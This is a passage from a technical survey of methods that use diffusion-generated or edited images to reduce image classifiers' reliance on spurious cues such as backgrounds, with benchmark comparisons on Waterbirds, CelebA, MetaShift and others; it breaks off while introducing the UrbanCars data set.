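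The text is "a photo of a S bird", where S is a word for waterbirds that the researchers learned by textual inversion. If the edit works, the new image shows a gull in front of the same bamboo, and the researchers add it to the training set with the label "waterbird".

The researchers learn the word S from images in the rare group, which makes bad masks less harmful. If the sparrow's mask includes some bamboo, the generator repaints that part too. A word learned from waterbirds on water might put water there, but one learned from waterbirds on land probably won't. In CelebA, the hair mask sometimes also covers the face. The word for "not blond" is learned from images of women who are not blond, so the repainted face is still a woman's.

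### Two filters

Some edits fail, so every edited image has to pass two filters. The first uses the classifier's probability for the old class. With x′ as the edited image, the condition is:

probability of "landbird" for x′ < average probability of "landbird" over all landbird training images

If the average is 0.97 and the picture of the gull still gets 0.99, the filter removes it, since the repainting probably failed. This test is lenient when the classifier fits its training images well, because the average is then close to 1 and a picture with a probability of 0.9 for "landbird" would pass.

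The second filter uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a class score among the pixels. Let x be the original image and f the score for the new class, "waterbird". The share of pixel k is:

IG(k) = (x′(k) − x(k)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(k) dα, with the derivative taken at x + α(x′ − x)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the sparrow to the gull, and the integral averages how strongly the score reacts to pixel k along the way. The filter adds up the shares inside the mask and keeps the image if the sum is above a threshold P:

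ρ = Σ M(k) · IG(k) > P

Suppose the score were 2a + 3b, where a and b are the values of two pixels on the bird. If the edit raises a from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers b from 0.4 to 0.2, a contributes 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 and b contributes 3 · (−0.2) = −0.6. The sum is 0.2, below the threshold of 1 that Yazdan Parast and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

Integrated gradients summed over a whole image equal the total change in the score. Inpainting changes little outside the mask, so ρ is close to the whole rise in the "waterbird" score. The two filters therefore test much the same thing. They can still give different results, for example when the "waterbird" score rises but the probability of "landbird" was already so close to 1 that it hardly changes.

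Both filters use the classifier that needs correcting. Such networks respond to the bird as well as the background, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed with grey backgrounds. If this one used only the background, the sparrow and the gull would get the same scores, and hardly any edited image would pass. The filters also favour edits that already change the classifier's scores, and training on those may improve it least. Yazdan Parast and colleagues show examples of failed edits but don't report a human count of the kept images that show the right kind of bird.

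On Waterbirds, the filters removed 531 of the 1,300 edited landbirds and 393 of the 1,112 edited waterbirds. The number of waterbirds on land rose from 56 to about 820.

### Retraining and results

The last step trains the classifier further on the real and edited images together:

total loss = L(real images) + γ₁ · L(edited images of one class) + γ₂ · L(edited images of the other class)

Each L is an average over the images of that kind in the current batch. Yazdan Parast and colleagues set γ₁ to 6 and γ₂ to 10 on Waterbirds, which gives the edited images 16 times the weight of the real ones. The factor is 9 on CelebA and 5 on MetaShift. In this phase the network learns mainly from edited images, which it might also recognise by traces the generator leaves. Making and filtering the images took from half an hour for MetaShift to five hours for CelebA on one graphics processor.

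| Data set | Standard training, worst group / average | DDB, worst group / average | DDB without filters, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% / 90.2% | 93.0% / 93.6% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | 42.2% / 96.0% | 85.8% / 87.3% | 81.7% |
| MetaShift | 67.0% / 73.9% | 81.2% / 81.3% | 80.6% |

Filtering helped most on CelebA, where LangSAM had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wore hats. On MetaShift, the filters removed 299 of 400 edited dog images, often because the dog was tiny or missing in the original photo. But keeping all the bad images lowered accuracy on MetaShift by only 0.6 points, which is one or two test images.

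Without textual inversion, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9%. With a word learned from 10, 20, 30 or 40 images, it was 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3%, respectively. The learned word seems to help, but there is no obvious reason why 30 images should work so much better than 20 or 40. The 93.0% result varied by only ±0.1 when the model was retrained, but the edited images were not generated again for each run. A fresh set could probably move the result by a point or two.

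On CelebA, average accuracy fell by 8.7 points, which is about 1,700 more mistakes in a test set of 19,962 people. But the number of blond men classified correctly rose from 76 to at least 154 out of 180. The edited images may not be responsible for all of either change. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a reduced training set in which half the people were blond, compared with only 15% in the full set. A network trained on the reduced set will label more people blond, which improves accuracy for blond men and lowers it for the much larger number of people who aren't blond. They report no result for the reduced set without edited images.

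Choosing images by low loss also worked poorly on CelebA. Of the 12,000 images of non-blond people that the researchers edited, 5,125 showed women, and giving them blond hair only added to a group that already had 22,880 images. When the researchers used gender labels to control how many images they added to each rare group, worst-group accuracy reached 87.1%.

### The group labels that remain

DDB needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses group information in two places. It learns each class's word from 20 to 40 images of the rare group, which the researchers take either from a labelled validation set or from the training images with the highest loss. They also choose settings, such as the number of images to edit and the weights γ₁ and γ₂, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a group label for every validation image.

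Tuning of this kind can matter more than the method itself. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also do without group labels for the training images. They train a standard network for a limited time and collect the set E of training images that it gets wrong. They then train a second network with a higher weight λ on those images:

total loss = λ · (sum of the losses in E) + (sum of the losses of all other images)

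This works if the mistakes come mostly from rare groups. On Waterbirds, E contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of E. More than half of E consisted of waterbirds on water, which have the usual background but belong to the smaller class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they were still useful. Replacing each image in E with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it matters how many images come from each group, but not much which ones.

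When Liu and colleagues tuned the settings on average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The tuning doesn't need many labels, though, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report no such test for DDB, which has at least as many settings to tune.

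### Rebalancing without new images

A developer who has group labels can also rebalance the data by discarding images. Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used this method to reach a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

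They also tried keeping all the images and drawing from each group equally often, which gave 87.6% and 84.3%. This works only if training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the network's weights small. Otherwise the network eventually fits every training image, and drawing an image more often has little effect once its loss is almost zero. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak restrictions, equal drawing lost an average of 12 points across four data sets, two of them text, while subsampling lost 1.5.

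Their result for standard training most weakens the case for newer methods. They tried 50 random combinations of settings, picked the best by worst-group validation accuracy, and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Against these figures, DDB's gain shrinks from 18.4 to 7.5 points on Waterbirds and from 43.6 to 6.1 points on CelebA. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different code, but the 42.2% baseline on CelebA clearly makes DDB look better than it should.

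Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, needs a group label for every training image. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the highest, over all groups g, of the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) in group g

Group DRO gives each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high, and multiplies each image's update to the network by its group's weight. With ordinary training settings, it reached 41.1% on CelebA, the same as standard training. The network had fitted all the training images, so no group still had a high loss. A strong penalty on large network weights prevented this and raised the result to 86.7%.

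Accuracy also drops more from training to testing for small groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the waterbirds. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset from 84.6% to 90.5%. With a wider search of settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

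Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining method, DFR, is the closest competitor to DDB because it gets its group labels from the same validation set. It retrains the last layer on equal numbers of validation images from each group. Waterbirds has only about 500 such images for 2,048 units, so the researchers add a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%.

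Retraining the last layer works better on images the network has not already trained on. On CelebA, retraining it on a balanced part of the training set gave 80.7%. The result was 89.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues left all blond men out of the network's initial training and used them only to retrain the last layer. In the first case, the network had presumably memorised the blond men, so its units responded to them differently than they would to new ones.

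### Where generation adds something

| Method | Group labels used, apart from tuning | Waterbirds, worst group / average | CelebA, worst group / average | MetaShift, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, well tuned | none | 85.5% / – | 79.7% / – | – |
| Group subsampling | all training images | 89.1% / – | 85.6% / – | – |
| Group DRO | all training images | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | – |
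| Just Train Twice | none | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 64.6% / 74.4% |
| DFR | validation images | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 72.8% / 77.5% |
| DDB | at most 20 to 40 images per class | 93.0% / 93.6% | 85.8% / 87.3% | 81.2% / 81.3% |

On Waterbirds, DDB and DFR perform equally well, but DFR takes only minutes and needs no generator. On CelebA, DFR's accuracy is 2.5 points higher in the worst group and 4 points higher on average. On these two data sets, anyone who has already labelled the validation set for tuning would do better to retrain the last layer with DFR than to use DDB.

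MetaShift is different because its rare groups are empty. In the version that Yazdan Parast and colleagues use, all 611 training cats appear with sofas or beds and all 512 training dogs with benches or bikes. Reweighting cannot fill the empty groups, but inpainting can create the missing images, such as a dog on a sofa. DFR has to rely on the validation set, which contains just 34 cats and 47 dogs, all with shelves, as in the test images.

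This advantage was measured on a small test set of 201 cats and 259 dogs, where "worst group" means the class with the lower accuracy. DDB's 8.4-point lead over DFR is probably real, but its lead over Decompose-and-Compose is less certain. Decompose-and-Compose combines the object from one training image with the surroundings from another, without a diffusion model, and reached 78.3%. Most of the gain over standard training therefore seems to come from having the missing combinations at all, rather than from how well a generator renders them.

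### Keeping the cue and repainting the rest

DDB repaints the object and keeps its surroundings, while Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis (SCGS) keeps the region that misled the classifier and repaints everything else. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) describe SCGS in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*. It starts from training images that a standard network misclassifies. Suppose the network classifies a dog on a bed as a cat. A heat map shows which regions led to the answer "cat", ideally those covering the bed. SCGS keeps the strongest regions and uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the rest of the image from the true label, "dog". This produces a new picture of a dog with the same bed.

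Different mistakes can have different causes, so Li and colleagues sort the misclassified images of each class into two or four clusters of similar images, then sample 20% of the images across the clusters. Nobody has to name the object or the cue. But the method fails if the heat map covers the dog's ears instead of the bed, and Li and colleagues describe no filter that would catch this. The method also needs a network that still makes mistakes on its training images.

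These are their worst-group accuracies, including a comparison in which Stable Diffusion redrew the whole image without a mask:

| Data set | Standard training | Whole image redrawn | SCGS | Just Train Twice | Just Train Twice with SCGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.2% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 66.2% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

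Redrawing the whole image produced about half of the gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds and nearly four fifths of it on CelebA. So a good part of the benefit may come from adding more images like the ones the network got wrong, which Just Train Twice does by repeating them. Like DDB, SCGS showed its clearest gain on MetaShift. Combined with Just Train Twice, it added 12.2 points there but only 1.9 and 1.0 on the other two data sets, about as much as the results varied between runs. Li and colleagues say the method does little on large data sets, perhaps because the extra images hardly change the overall mixture.

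### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Both methods need to separate an image into regions. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a search, much like DiME's, to find an edit for each training image. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.) A "teacher" then compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the core feature has changed.

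Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. To change its answer to "not blond", the search may turn a blond woman into a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the new image "blond" and the researchers add it to the training set with that label. If the search had darkened her hair instead, the classifier's new answer would be right and the edit would reveal no fault. After a round of such edits, the researchers retrain the classifier and repeat the process. They choose the round with the highest share of validation edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, so they don't need group labels for tuning either.

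Bender and colleagues used a strong correlation and only 1,000 training images in the first four of these tests. The scores are averages over the four groups, so they aren't comparable to worst-group accuracies.

| Data set | Cue | Original classifier | Best of five other methods | Counterexample method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey squares | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
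| Smiling faces | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue with and without cancer | hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

One of the other methods used the same diffusion model to alter training images at random, which made no difference on three of the five data sets. Edits have to target the classifier's weakness, and the search has to be good at finding it. When DiME replaced the researchers' own search program, the repair lowered the score on cancer tissue to 48.4%.

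The method can handle spurious features that a mask can't isolate, such as size in the follicle images. A follicle is a structure around an egg cell, and the task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells inside. Growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images. A mask can't keep or repaint a follicle's size separately from the follicle itself. Before the repair, the search changed a follicle's size to get a different answer from the classifier, and afterwards it changed the inner cells.

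In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network rather than a person. Bender and colleagues call this network an oracle, and they trained it on data without the artificial correlation. They describe the comparison as unfair to their own method because the other methods received perfect group labels. But the oracle is at least as valuable as those labels, and a developer who had the data to train one could use it as the classifier.

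Only the test with grey squares used a human teacher, who improved the classifier, but less than the oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the quality of the answers matters a lot. Judging whether a generated square changed its brightness is easy, but Bender and colleagues did not test how reliably a pathologist could judge generated tissue. They also say that labelling thousands of images by hand would be impractical.

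## Training on balanced sets of generated images

A text-to-image model can generate whole new images, rather than edit existing photographs, from prompts such as "a photo of a landbird on water". If these are added to the training set until every combination of class and background has the same number of images, the background no longer predicts the class. However, the new images share traces of the generator, and if they are added only to the rare combinations, those traces can become a new spurious feature.

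### When "looks generated" predicts the class

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, describe this problem. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of landbirds and 1,000 of waterbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. Someone then adds 900 generated landbirds on water and 900 generated waterbirds on land, so that each of the four groups has 950 images. These are the (invented) counts for the images with water:

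| Images with a water background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 | 950 |
| Generated images | 900 | 0 |

Water alone no longer predicts the label, because half of the birds on water are landbirds. But a network that can recognise generated images can label those "landbird" and the photographs "waterbird". It would be right on 1,850 of the 1,900 images, or 97.4%, without using the bird at all. On land, it can label generated images "waterbird" and photographs "landbird". Test images are all photographs, so a network using this rule would again label an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water. Diffusion Driven Balancing carries the same risk, since edited images make up over nine tenths of its waterbirds on land.

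One could instead add equal numbers of generated images to all four groups. Qraitem and colleagues prove that this doesn't remove the problem either. Whatever generated images one adds to a data set with this kind of correlation,

P(class | background, source) ≠ P(class)

where the source is "photograph" or "generated". The reason is simple. The original photographs stay in the training set, and among them water still goes with waterbirds. A network could use the water in photographs and the bird in generated images. The theorem doesn't show that a network will do this, only that the option exists if it can tell the two sources apart.

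Networks can still distinguish generated images from real ones, even with recent generators. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four generators to make 32,200 counterparts of ImageNet photographs. As a deliberate worst case, they constructed a two-class classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones, so it must have distinguished the two. Among networks with ordinary training, however, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists three likely ways in which generated images differ from real ones: distorted textures and shapes, distorted fine detail, and less variety.

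The clearest example of the shortcut comes from a different task, class-incremental learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages and may not keep photographs of the old ones. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026), a generator redraws the old classes from stored captions, and the network trains on these images together with photographs of the new classes, so every photograph in training shows a new class. After ten stages, the network assigned most test photographs of classes from the first nine stages to classes from the tenth. It was still accurate when it had to choose only among the classes of a single stage, so it had learned what the old classes look like.

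### Generated images first, photographs second

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to keep the two sources apart in time:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group and train the network on these alone.
2. Train the network further on the real images, in the standard way or with a method such as Group DRO.

Neither step mixes real and generated images, so telling them apart never helps the network predict the class. The second step can bring back the original correlation, but the network begins that step with features that worked equally well in all groups.

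They tested this on three data sets. In CelebA-HQ, the task is to recognise smiles, and gender is the cue. In UTKFace, the task is to tell men from women, and age is the cue. SpuCo Animals has small dogs indoors, big dogs outdoors, and landbirds and waterbirds on their usual backgrounds. By discarding images from the rare groups, the researchers raised the share of images that follow the correlation in steps from 90% (95% for SpuCo Animals) to 99.9%. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and all methods received the same number of generated images. These are the results for SpuCo Animals, averaged over the levels of correlation:

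| Training of a ResNet-50 | Photographs, worst group / average over groups | Generated images, worst group / average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% / 68.1% | – |
| Generated images only | 51.2% / 77.0% | – |
| Rare groups filled with generated images | 59.5% / 75.6% | 68.7% / 82.5% |
| Balanced generated set added | 48.9% / 76.8% | 80.7% / 91.1% |
| Photographs, then generated images | 59.6% / 82.8% | – |
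| Generated images, then photographs | 72.6% / 83.4% | 89.2% / 96.3% |

Training on the generated images last instead of first lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points. On the two sets of faces, the mixed methods got much worse as the correlation grew stronger, while the two-step method stayed about the same. Averaged over all three data sets, worst-group accuracy was 70.3% with the two-step method and 52.6% with a balanced generated set added to the training data. Using Group DRO or resampling in the second step added about three points.

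It is less certain that the generator's traces explain the difference. In two-dimensional maps of the networks' internal features, photographs and generated images formed separate clusters after mixed training and overlapped more after two-step training. This fits the explanation, but a network can represent a difference without using it. The results on generated images are a better test. If a network uses the rule from the invented table, it should label a generated waterbird on water "landbird". Filling the rare groups gave the lowest worst-group accuracy on generated images, but Qraitem and colleagues do not report which group was worst.

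Balance accounts for only part of the gain. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with pretraining on a balanced generated set. When the generated set had the same imbalance as the real one, accuracy still rose to 69.6%, nearly half of the improvement. Prompts that left out gender reached only 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion has its own gender imbalance.

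*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) describes another method, which uses the object's location in each generated image to discourage reliance on both backgrounds and generation traces during training. The location is available because the program that builds the image places the object.

### Four ways to generate the images

Qraitem and colleagues' images depend on how well the generator follows a prompt. When Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, asked Stable Diffusion for waterbirds on land, more than half of the pictures contained water, even with an explicit instruction to leave it out. They compared four ways of generating images for each group:

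- Plain Stable Diffusion gets only a prompt, such as "photo of a waterbird on land".
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains the generator further on real images of one group. It leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones, so that W′ = W + B·A. With a rank of 16, the setting that Basu and colleagues used, adapting a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix means learning 32,000 numbers instead of a million.
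- DreamBooth, unlike textual inversion, also trains the generator itself, here on up to 100 images of a group, and ties their look to a new marker word, [V]. The prompt is then "photo of a [V] bird".
- Clustered DreamBooth first sorts each group into sets of similar images and adapts a separate generator to each. Developers designed DreamBooth for a handful of pictures of one thing, such as a particular dog, and a group like "blond men" contains many different people.

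Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each group and kept the 75% that CLIP rated most similar to the class name and to the group's real images. They trained a ResNet-50 on the kept images and then retrained only its last layer on the real data, because training the whole network further might bring the correlation back. Qraitem and colleagues appear to have had the same problem. In some settings, they chose a learning rate as low as 10⁻⁹ for the second step, which can hardly have changed the network's weights.

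### Results as the rare groups shrink

Basu and colleagues tested each method on the usual training sets and on versions in which 99.9% of the images follow the correlation. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the usual set first:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% / 29.0% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 74.3% / 31.0% |
| *From Fake to Real* | 69.5% / 57.3% | 68.9% / 22.8% | 67.4% / 55.0% |
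| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6% / 69.9% | 76.4% / 77.1% | 62.0% / 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% / 61.5% | 82.3% / 73.5% | 68.6% / 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% / 82.4% | 82.1% / 78.8% | 57.9% / 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 23.5% | 88.9% / 27.2% | 81.6% / 30.5% |

Group DRO was best on all three of the usual datasets. With the stronger correlation, it fell below standard training, while the four generation methods stayed between 60% and 84%. This is probably because Group DRO can only reweight existing images. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, 0.1% is about five images, which a network can memorise. Basu and colleagues tested no correlation strengths between these two levels, so the results don't show how strong the correlation must be before generation becomes the better choice.

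The researchers had too few images of the rare groups to adapt a generator to them, so they adapted it to the common groups and used the prompt to change the cue or the class. For instance, a generator adapted to blond women produced the images of blond men. This worked for birds and hair, but on UTKFace, a generator adapted to boys and prompted for girls often produced grey pictures, pictures in another style, or more boys. Unadapted Stable Diffusion did best there. Even on the usual version of UTKFace, only clustered DreamBooth beat standard training.

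The generation methods save little labelling compared with Group DRO. The three adapted generators need real images sorted by group, and clustered DreamBooth sorts them further within each group. Basic DreamBooth would probably work with a hundred labelled images per group. Writing prompts for plain Stable Diffusion takes no group labels, but the writer must know the spurious cue to name it. Retraining the last layer requires only class labels. The researchers used the same training settings for all data sets, so they needed no group labels to tune the classifier.

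Experimental evidence supports training on real and generated images in separate steps. Training on real images and clustered DreamBooth images together in a single step, with all groups equally large, gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.7% on CelebA, no better than standard training. The two-step version reached 84.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.1% with one step and 88.1% with two. This pattern is consistent with a network that treats generated images separately, but the two versions also differ in how they use real images, which train the whole network in the single step and only the last layer in the two-step version.

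Retraining the last layer helped little on two of the data sets. Before that step, networks trained only on clustered DreamBooth images already reached 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. On CelebA, training the whole network on a balanced subset of the real images worked better as a second step, reaching 88.8%, about the same as Group DRO.

### Generating the correlation on purpose

A generator that copies the correlation in its training data can be useful too. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, use one to find the rare images in a data set without group labels. (They also abbreviate their method to DDB, but it has nothing to do with Diffusion Driven Balancing.)

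Just Train Twice uses a first network's mistakes to find rare images, but that network may soon memorise the rare images in its own training set. Ciranni and colleagues instead train the first network, the helper, only on generated images, so it can't have memorised the real ones.

They train a diffusion model from scratch on the biased data, with the class as its only guide. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, most of the generated ones will be too. Each step of the generation combines two predictions of the noise:

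prediction = (1 + w) · (prediction given the class) − w · (prediction without the class)

With w above zero, this exaggerates whatever the model associates with the class, which for waterbirds includes water. The helper learns from these pictures and then classifies the real training images. It tends to misclassify waterbirds on land.

Ciranni and colleagues use the helper in two ways. The first marks a real image as rare if the helper misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the mean, and passes the resulting groups to Group DRO. The second gives each real image a weight while the main network trains:

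weight = helper's loss / (helper's loss + main network's loss)

If the helper's loss on a waterbird on land is 4 and the main network's is 1, the image's weight is 0.8. If the helper's loss on a waterbird on water is 0.1 and the main network's is 0.4, the weight is 0.2. The main network trains only on real images, so it can't learn to use traces left by the generator as a shortcut.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with the first version and 91.6% with the second, about the same as for Group DRO with true labels. In a set of faces where gender predicts age in 99.5% of the training images, accuracy on the images that break the correlation rose from 60.1% with standard training to 74.7% with the first version and 70.9% with the second. On CIFAR-10, a data set without a planted cue, the method did not lower accuracy.

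How much the exaggeration contributes is unclear, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 87.9% and 87.1% with w = 0. The published results use w = 1, the best of five values in both versions, but a developer without group labels couldn't have known which value to pick. Much of the benefit may come from applying the helper to images it wasn't trained on. That doesn't require a generator, because a helper could be trained on half of the real images and applied to the other half. Ciranni and colleagues also report that the helper identified common and rare images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds. If that figure covers the whole training set, labeling every image common would have been more accurate, at 95%. Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 faces took about 14 hours, even at only 64 by 64 pixels.

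### Generated chest X-rays

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to adapt Stable Diffusion to X-rays from Stanford Hospital, training 2.4 million parameters instead of 860 million. They turned the hospital's labels into captions such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing pneumonia" and generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each disease label.

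The disease labels were therefore balanced, but balance by sex, age and race is much less clear because only about 10% of the generated images came with this information. The real Stanford images used for comparison were a subset that the researchers had already balanced by disease and demographic group, so it is hard to tell which imbalance the generated images corrected.

These are the AUCs of one of their classifiers, a ResNet-50 that had first learned from X-rays and radiology reports:

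| Training images | Stanford | Boston hospital | ChestX-ray14 | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from all three collections | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Real and generated | 0.841 | 0.821 | 0.858 | 0.902 |
| Generated only | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.872 |

Generated images raised the AUC on every test set, but the gain on the Boston set was less than a point. The mixed classifier was trained on images from every real collection used in the test, so the study doesn't show how it would do at a new hospital. This matters because, according to *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, training methods meant to make results fairer often fail on data from elsewhere.

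Rehman and colleagues also report that AUC differed less between groups of patients as the share of generated training images rose from 0% to 100%. The gap fell from 0.030 to 0.003 between the sexes, from 0.062 to 0.010 between races, and from 0.058 to 0.008 between age groups. Average AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. These averages are inconsistent with the table, where the same type of network scored at most 0.818 after training on real images alone. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the smaller gaps are weak evidence of fairer results for real patients.

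The researchers compared heat maps to measure how much the classifiers relied on shortcuts. In one example, the classifier trained on real images responded to a shoulder and a pacemaker, while the one trained on generated images responded more to the diseased area. Overlap with reference regions rose from 0.85 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also plotted internal features in two dimensions, and demographic groups overlapped more for generated data. Neither measure tests whether a patient's sex or a pacemaker changes the diagnosis. Xing and colleagues' causal model of chest X-rays allows a more direct test.

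### Using the generator as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify images itself, without generating any training data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train one to remove noise from images given their class. To classify a new image, they add noise to it, let the model predict that noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error:

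answer = the class y that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

The error roughly measures how improbable the image is for that class. For a waterbird on land in Waterbirds, the background favours "landbird" by 95% to 5%, or 19 to 1. If the details of the bird are 1,000 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird, and bird and background are independent within each class, the combined odds favour "waterbird" by about 53 to 1.

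An ordinary classifier could learn the same weighting, but its training does less to produce it. Once the classifier labels most images correctly from the water, the loss on those images is close to zero and they change the model little. The diffusion model must also model the bird, because it has to predict the noise everywhere in the image. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a collection of online comments, using a language model in place of the diffusion model. The training signal from the common groups soon vanished for an ordinary classifier but not for the generative one. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well, without giving it the class, made no difference. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

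They compared the approach with standard training on five benchmarks. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images. The second number is accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Data set | Standard training, usual test data / harder test | Generative classifier, usual test data / harder test |
|---|---|---|
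| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

On CelebA, equal sampling of the classes reached 68.9% in the worst group, almost as much as the generative classifier.

The gains here are relative to standard networks trained from scratch. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' tests, which used ImageNet pretraining and group labels for tuning, standard training did better than the generative classifier on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But Li and colleagues used no group labels, even for tuning. Without them, Just Train Twice did worse than the generative classifier on both datasets, despite pretraining.

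The diffusion model also relied on outside data, because it worked on images compressed by a pretrained network. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted to each data set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

In simulations with a simple linear model, the generative approach stopped relying on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples when the core feature was very consistent. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative model did worse than the ordinary one on both common and rare groups. They conclude that neither approach is always better. The diffusion version is also slow because it runs the network 100 times per class for each image. With two classes, it needs 200 runs, compared with one for a ResNet-50, and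 Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractical.

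## What a good score shows about robustness

A worst-group accuracy of 93% on Waterbirds means that a network usually recognises the bird even when the background points to the other class. Calling the network robust also assumes that it doesn't rely on some other cue that Waterbirds doesn't test for, and that swapped backgrounds resemble the changes it will meet in use. On the first assumption, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests mainly confirm that a network avoids certain known cues, and don't check whether it uses features that matter for the task.

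### Two cues at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a data set called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in settings such as alleys, next to a fire hydrant or a stop sign, while country cars usually appear in settings such as forest roads, next to a cow or a horse.

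In the training set, 95% of the cars in each class have the matching background and 95% have the matching object, independently of each other. Both cues match the car in 0.95 · 0.95 = 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class, so only about 10 images per class have neither the matching background nor the matching object.

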